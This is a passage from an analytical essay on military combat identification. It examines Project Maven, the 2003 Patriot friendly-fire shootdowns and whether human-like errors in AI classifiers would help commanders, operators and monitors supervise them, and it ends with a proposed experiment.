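Crews also fire on their own side in incidents that don't involve Patriot. The *Twenty-First Report* of the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee lists several from the 2003 Iraq war. On 25 March, a British Challenger 2 tank fired on another Challenger 2 outside Basra, killing two soldiers and wounding two. Three days later, a US A-10 attack aircraft mistakenly attacked a British combat vehicle, killing one soldier and wounding four.

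### Project Maven and human analysts

Early automated systems for interpreting military imagery were sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, according to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) by the US think tank SCSP. SCSP argues that these failures strengthened a belief that only human analysts could interpret complex scenes reliably. It calls Project Maven, launched in 2017, the most significant American attempt to change this. Maven uses machine learning to find objects in military imagery.

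Katrina Manson, who discusses Project Maven in Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project*, reported on its accuracy in 2024. In tests, human analysts with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified objects about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's accuracy fell to around 30% in snow. These figures are old and don't show how well current versions perform.

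These figures are also overall accuracies, so they don't show whether Maven and the analysts failed on the same objects. If both had labelled the same 1,000 objects, the analysts would have made 160 errors and Maven 400. The analysts would have been right on 240 of Maven's errors if all of their own errors were on objects Maven also got wrong, and on all 400 if none were. Kappa would be about 0.44 in the first case and −0.30 in the second, and it could fall anywhere between them.

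Either way, a careful analyst could have corrected at least 60% of Maven's errors. The minimum is this high because Maven was less accurate than the analysts, and it would fall as Maven improved. If Maven had also been 84% accurate, the two accuracies alone would not be enough to show that the analysts could correct any of its errors.

A supervisor could learn to expect more errors in snow. Snow may also make vehicles harder for analysts to identify, so the drop doesn't by itself show that Maven's errors are unlike people's.

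Manson points out that the military says there will always be a human in the loop, but wants AI in order to make decisions faster, perhaps faster than a person can follow. An analyst who re-examined every image could correct many of Maven's errors but would give up much of the speed.

### Imperfect identification aids

People can trust an imperfect aid too much or too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) showed students slides of terrain and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Explaining why the aid might err made the students trust and rely on it more, even when it did not deserve this. Knowing why a machine fails is therefore not enough to make people rely on it appropriately.

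Soldiers can also use aids that do not interpret pictures. In one type, a device on the rifle sends out a laser signal, and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply shows that the target is a friend, but no reply could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed.

How much silence reveals depends on how many friends are nearby. The table shows what would happen if a soldier aimed the device at 1,000 people, all of them friends or enemies, and one friendly transponder in ten had failed:

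| Friends | Enemies | Friends who do not reply | Share of silent people who are friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 9% |
| 800 | 200 | 80 | 29% |
| 980 | 20 | 98 | 83% |

The transponders are equally reliable in every row, but a soldier who shot at everyone who didn't reply would mostly hit enemies in the first row and friends in the last.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people use a combat identification aid better if they know how reliable it is. Twenty-four participants completed a simulated identification task with and without the aid, whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was. They measured how readily each participant fired and compared this with the best policy for that level of reliability.

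Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability for themselves, but those who knew how reliable it was relied on it more appropriately. People who believed the aid was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it. However, belief and reliance were not strongly related, so correcting someone's estimate may not be enough if they still distrust the aid.

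A soldier may also forget a reliability figure from a briefing, or the figure may change during an operation. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson therefore tested ways to display reliability alongside the aid's answer. One display used a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, while another showed reliability as a proportion. Participants were better at telling friends from enemies with the dimming graphic. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its answer and reliability appeared in one display than when the two appeared separately.

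In *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, Bryant and Smith (2011) compared an aid that queries a single target with one that shows the known positions of friendly forces. Both helped people tell friends from enemies, but the tracking aid also made people more willing to engage, possibly because they assumed anyone missing from the display was an enemy. If so, a friendly unit whose signal is lost could be in more danger with the tracking aid than without it.

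These experiments show that people can adjust how much they rely on an aid. They do not test whether human-like errors would help, because a transponder fails for reasons unrelated to what the target looks like, such as a flat battery.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires missiles to intercept them. On 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The misidentification happened in four steps:

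1. The Tornado began its descent, and its flight path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. These criteria covered many missiles from around the world and were therefore very broad.
2. A symbol on the crew's display indicated that such a missile was coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), but received no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
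4. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The computer's criteria for a hostile missile included the lack of an IFF reply, so the missing reply was not independent evidence for what the display showed. If the crew saw it as a second reason to fire, they counted the same clue twice, the mistake that Kong and colleagues model.

The battery could have used another set of IFF codes, which all coalition aircraft in Iraq were using, but it had not loaded them. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly even without a working IFF.

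A classifier with more human-like errors might have made no difference, because a person who knew only that an object was descending towards the battery and not answering its challenge might also have called it a missile. The crew needed information that the computer had not already used, such as the aircraft's planned route home. More time would also have helped, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

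The Ministry of Defence says the crew were fully trained, but on generic threats rather than on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. FlightGlobal quotes a separate report by US Central Command that calls them newly trained.

A Patriot battery also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing one person, after the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In the US Army Research Laboratory report *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two (18%) against friendly aircraft.

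Real targets were rare, which helps to explain that figure. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine ballistic missiles with about 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot batteries shot down one coalition aircraft for every 20,500 flights, yet almost one in five of their engagements was against a friendly aircraft. The rate per radar observation was even lower, because 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

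The same task force noted a mistake in the opposite direction, in which the crew of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they believed was an enemy missile system.

The Patriot system's errors were foreseeable to some extent. Hawley reports that operational tests had shown that the system could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and crew training did not cover it. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. The IFF failures were not a surprise either. The Defense Science Board reports that the encrypted version had performed poorly in many training exercises.

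Training made Patriot crews less likely to question the system. The organisational culture encouraged them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, and their exercises emphasised routine drills over judgement. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, which had weakened some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft.

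Hawley warns against blaming the crews too much, since they largely did what they were trained to do. Over 25 years, developers had added automation in stages, and the crew's job had changed from operating the system to supervising it. Neither training nor procedures had kept up. Designers had also paid little attention to which tasks they were leaving to the crew, or whether people could reasonably perform them.

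The largely automatic design suited a heavy missile attack, in which a crew would have no time to examine each target, but it was a poor fit for the Iraq war, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, repairing IFF and improving how air defence systems share information. Without better information, a crew with more control would still have had to decide within about a minute whether a descending object that gave no IFF reply was a missile.

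## Would human-like errors help the person supervising combat identification?

Human-like errors would probably make a machine's mistakes harder to catch for an operator who approves each target. They might help a commander decide where to use the machine, mainly in conditions where nobody has tested it. For a monitor who can only stop the machine, the effect depends on how much time the monitor has to look. These answers are inferences from laboratory studies of other tasks, because no experiment described here varied how human-like a combat identification system's errors were.

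The Pentagon's categories of weapon roughly match these three jobs. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon can carry out the whole engagement while a person watches and can intervene. An autonomous weapon needs no further human input once someone has activated it, so the last human decision is whether and where to use it.

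The supervisor's job also depends on how an army uses the weapon. Anduril marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", who steps in only if something goes wrong. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target.

### The commander who decides beforehand

A commander who approves a system before a mission can't catch its individual errors and can only anticipate them. That requires knowing how often the system will fail in the conditions it meets, but not which images it will get wrong.

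Suppose two machines each misidentify 100 of 1,000 vehicles, and 200 of the vehicles are in woodland. The first machine makes 60 of its errors in woodland, while the second has the same error rate everywhere. If the commander bans the use of either machine in woodland, the first makes 40 errors on the other 800 vehicles (5%) and the second makes 80 (10%). The first machine is safer under this rule, whether or not people also find woodland difficult.

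Human-like errors could help when there are no test results for the expected conditions. A commander who knows that people confuse vehicles in heat haze could guess that the machine will too. A person who makes the same errors as the machine is less likely to catch them, but this doesn't matter if nobody checks the individual identifications.

However, people may have identified the targets before the machine does. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation of enemy tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. If analysts had mistaken friendly tanks for enemy ones, the drones' own identification could be the last chance to catch the error, and drones that made the same mistakes as the analysts would be less likely to catch it.

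### The operator who approves each target

For an operator, catching errors matters more, because the purpose of the operator's approval is to stop the machine's mistakes. Suppose a machine examines 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them hostile, and correctly classifies 90% of the hostile vehicles and 90% of the others. It proposes 180 targets, and 90 of them are false alarms.

An operator with the same accuracy as the machine but unrelated errors would approve about 9 of the 90 false alarms. If error consistency between the operator and the machine were 0.4 on both kinds of vehicle, the operator would approve about 41. The operator would also approve slightly more of the real enemies, 85 instead of 81. These figures assume that seeing the machine's answer doesn't influence the operator's judgment, though it often does influence people.

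In both cases, the operator never sees the 10 enemies that the machine missed. Predicting these misses could help, because an operator who knew that the machine often missed vehicles under netting could search for those vehicles without waiting for the machine to propose them.

### The monitor who can only stop the system

A monitor has to catch an error before the weapon fires, but may have several engagements to watch at once. A monitor who can predict errors knows which engagements to watch, which matters more when there is less time.

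A monitor who doubts an identification can stop the engagement without knowing what the object is. In the earlier example, the 180 images that the supervisor felt unsure about included 62 of the machine's errors when kappa was 0.4 and 36 when it was 0. Stopping the machine on all 180 would prevent those errors, but would also stop 118 correct identifications in the first case and 144 in the second. Human-like errors would therefore help a monitor who has time to notice that an object looks ambiguous but not to identify it. A monitor with time to identify every object would catch more errors if they were unlike a person's.

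Holding fire can be dangerous. If the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been right that it was a missile, holding fire could have killed them. A supervisor who sees only symbols, as that crew did, can't tell which objects a person would struggle to recognise, so human-like errors would be no easier to predict.

More people may soon supervise combat identification. The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new version describes a future in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, whereas people initiate actions now. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

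### The analogy with soldiers

The best argument for human-like errors is that commanders already delegate identification to soldiers who make them. Officers know that soldiers misjudge vehicles at dusk or when tired, and can ask for a second report or order them to hold fire until the target is closer. If a machine failed in the same circumstances, much of this experience would carry over. Officers could then draw on a lifetime of learning what people find hard to see, including in conditions that nobody thought to test.

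Human-like errors would help a commander most in untested conditions, but nobody has measured whether the machine's errors are still human-like there. A commander who had learned to predict its errors under mild distortions could be badly wrong about severe ones, where Xu and colleagues found that convolutional networks' errors were much less human-like.

Officers also know more about their soldiers than just which objects they confuse. A soldier can say "I'm not sure" or explain what they saw, while a model might make the same mistake and report high confidence. Some human errors come from fatigue or fear, which a model doesn't have, so an officer's experience with those errors would not help predict the model's.

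Soldiers also differ from one another, so if three of them look at a vehicle, one may notice something the other two missed. Three copies of the same model given the same picture will normally make the same mistake, even if the model's errors are human-like. A commander used to relying on several soldiers could therefore underestimate the risk of relying on several drones that run the same model.

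A supporter could reply that commanders must extrapolate from test results too, and that a rough guide is better than none. A cautious commander could use the analogy only to restrict the machine, keeping it out of untested conditions that people find hard without assuming it is safe in those that people find easy. If the machine's errors were not human-like, the commander would lose some opportunities to use it but would not have trusted it more because of the analogy.

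### Deceiving the person and the machine together

A machine with human-like errors would be easier for an opponent to fool, because the opponent could test decoys and camouflage on their own soldiers. Suppose they drape a tank so that people mistake it for a truck. At the error rates in the earlier two-observer example, the draped tank would fool the machine about 52% of the time if kappa were 0.4, compared with 20% if kappa were 0. These figures are rough because they treat the draped tank as an ordinary image that people happen to get wrong.

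The opponent would need a copy of the machine, or many attempts in the field, to fool one that saw differently from people. But such a machine may have weaknesses that people don't. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) warned that image recognition is "brittle", can fail unpredictably and is vulnerable to an opponent's countermeasures. A painted pattern might make a model miss a tank that a person would recognise.

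An operator looking at the picture would probably notice the tank. With an autonomous weapon, nobody would be looking, so the differences between machine and human vision would not protect against the pattern. The commander would need a machine that could be fooled by fewer tricks of any kind, or a second machine with different weaknesses. Human-like errors are therefore most dangerous when a person is supposed to catch the deception.

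### Trust and accuracy

Supervisors may also trust a machine too much because it seems to see as they do. Participants in the study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues rated aids that made human-like errors as more accurate than other, equally accurate aids. A supervisor with the same impression might check the machine less often, and would catch fewer of its errors when they did check.

A supervisor who sees a good machine make an absurd mistake may instead lose confidence in it and ignore it when it is right, as Dzindolet's students did with a reliable aid. In identification experiments, people relied on an aid more appropriately when a display showed how reliable it was, so it may be easier to correct trust through the display than by changing the machine's errors.

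The other drawback is that accuracy fell when blurring made a model's errors more human-like. Even if a future model avoided this loss, the supervisor would still have trouble catching the errors that remained.

### What official texts require

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires weapons to have demonstrated suitable performance and reliability under realistic conditions. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what an appropriate level is or who decides.

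The current version of the directive dates from January 2023. In 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days, but no revised text appears to be public.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because of their indiscriminate effects. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supports a draft UN text that would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. It also supports testing in realistic and varied environments, and says that a weapon's identification of targets should be adequately predictable and reliable.

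The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. This would rule out targets such as a civilian bus, which becomes a lawful target while it carries troops but may have returned to civilian use by the time a weapon strikes. The restriction would avoid cases in which two identical-looking buses differ in legal status, but it wouldn't help a machine distinguish a friendly tank from an enemy tank of the same type.

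Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates predictability (what a system will do) from understandability (why it does it). It also distinguishes whether a system performs as consistently as it did in testing from whether people can anticipate its individual actions in the field. Human-like errors are relevant mainly to anticipating individual actions, whereas most testing measures consistency.

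The latest UN text is weaker than the draft that the ICRC supported. The July draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In September 2026, government experts adopted the final version as a non-binding report under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that this version omits all four requirements but affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

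Some of the idea remains. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, the group's chair tells a preparatory meeting that people must be able to understand how an autonomous weapon will be used and what effects it is likely to have in different circumstances.

In November, the treaty's members agreed to develop an instrument on these weapons, and the experts will report back in 2028 (Stanciuc, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, 2026). The members did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. But the experts can still recommend one (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

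Nothing in the directive's main requirements, the ICRC's recommendations, UNIDIR's definitions or the published accounts of the UN report calls for human-like errors. A machine could meet these requirements even if it failed in ways no person would, as long as tests showed when it failed and users could limit the consequences. Too many errors could keep a machine from meeting them, even if those errors were human-like.

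### Limits, confidence and abstention

A developer could help supervisors predict a machine's errors without making those errors human-like. The most direct way is to measure how often the machine fails in each condition and allow its use only where the failure rate is acceptable. This suits commanders, who have to set such limits anyway.

The drawback is the amount of testing. If a machine makes no errors on 300 images from one condition, we can be 95% confident that its error rate in that condition is below about 1%. Four kinds of weather, five distances, three levels of light and ten types of vehicle make 600 combinations, so testing each one this thoroughly would take 180,000 images. Even then, an opponent could introduce a new kind of camouflage that the tests didn't cover. Knowledge of human vision might help predict the machine's errors in untested conditions, if someone had shown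 that its errors remained human-like in those conditions.

Calibrated confidence is more useful to an operator because it gives a separate warning for each image. But calibration can fail when the mix of targets changes. Suppose a machine calibrated on equal numbers of hostile and harmless vehicles reports that a vehicle is 90% likely to be hostile, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only one vehicle in ten is hostile in the field, the odds before looking are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1. The same evidence then gives odds of 1 to 1, so the vehicle is only 50% likely to be hostile. An operator who trusted the 90% figure would approve far too many false alarms.

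A machine can also abstain when a picture is very different from those in its training set. It can detect this by, for example, comparing the network's internal activity with its activity on familiar pictures. Abstaining works best when the picture is strange to the machine but easy for a person, like an object in an unusual pose. It therefore works well when the machine's errors are unlike a person's, because the person can often identify what the machine can't. If both find the same pictures hard, the machine will pass many of its difficult cases to someone who can't identify them either.

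Abstention has two limits. A good decoy looks like a familiar target, so the machine may not classify it as unfamiliar. The person monitoring the machine may also have no time to take over, and in that case the weapon needs a safe default, such as holding fire.

These methods are easier to check than predictions based on human-like errors, because developers can compare them with the machine's record without measuring how people err. They can still fail in new conditions, so a supervisor might want to use several together.

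### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would compare three models that have the same accuracy and make the same numbers of false alarms and missed enemies:

- **Human-like:** its error consistency with people is about 0.4.
- **Regular but not human-like:** its error consistency is about 0, but its errors follow a pattern that people can learn, such as failing on vehicles seen from behind.
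- **Irregular:** its error consistency is about 0, and its errors follow no visible pattern.

The second model separates the effect of human-likeness from that of regularity. The researchers could train many models and choose three that match, so the errors would come from real systems.

The participants should be trained military observers, such as image analysts and vehicle crews. To measure error consistency, a separate group of observers would first label at least 1,000 images without seeing any model's answers. The images should be taken with the cameras and at the distances that supervisors would use in practice, and include friendly, hostile, neutral and civilian objects, some of them partly hidden or camouflaged. Hostile objects should be rare in at least one part of the experiment. Military exercises would be a good source of images, because the organisers would know what each object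 was.

Each participant would work with one model and practise with feedback. In the forecasting test, they would see new images without the model's answers and estimate how likely the model was to be wrong on each. Their score would be the chance that they gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen image the model got wrong than to a randomly chosen image it got right, so guessing would score 50%. In other trials, they would see only a description of the conditions and estimate how often the model would fail, which is closer to a commander's job.

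The catching test would use different images, since making a forecast could lead people to check more carefully. Participants would see the model's answer and either accept or reject it. The researchers would record how many errors and how many correct answers the participants rejected. Some participants would have one second per image and others as long as they wanted, and some could consult a second sensor. Another set of trials would represent a monitor's job by showing several engagements at once, which participants could only stop.

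The experiment wouldn't need many participants. Suppose they flag the images on which they expect the model to fail. In the earlier calculation, a supervisor who judged by their own uncertainty would flag 31% of a machine's errors if kappa were 0.4 and 18% if it were 0. About 30 participants per model would give roughly a 90% chance of detecting that difference, if each saw 400 images, 80 of which the model got wrong, and their true rates of flagging errors varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Detecting a smaller difference would take more people.

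Near the end, the researchers should stop giving feedback and introduce a condition that participants have not practised, such as dust or a new type of decoy. If the analogy with soldiers is right, participants working with the human-like model should predict its errors in the new condition better than participants working with the regular model predict that model's errors. If they predict no better and also catch fewer errors, there would be little reason to give up accuracy to make a model's errors more human-like.
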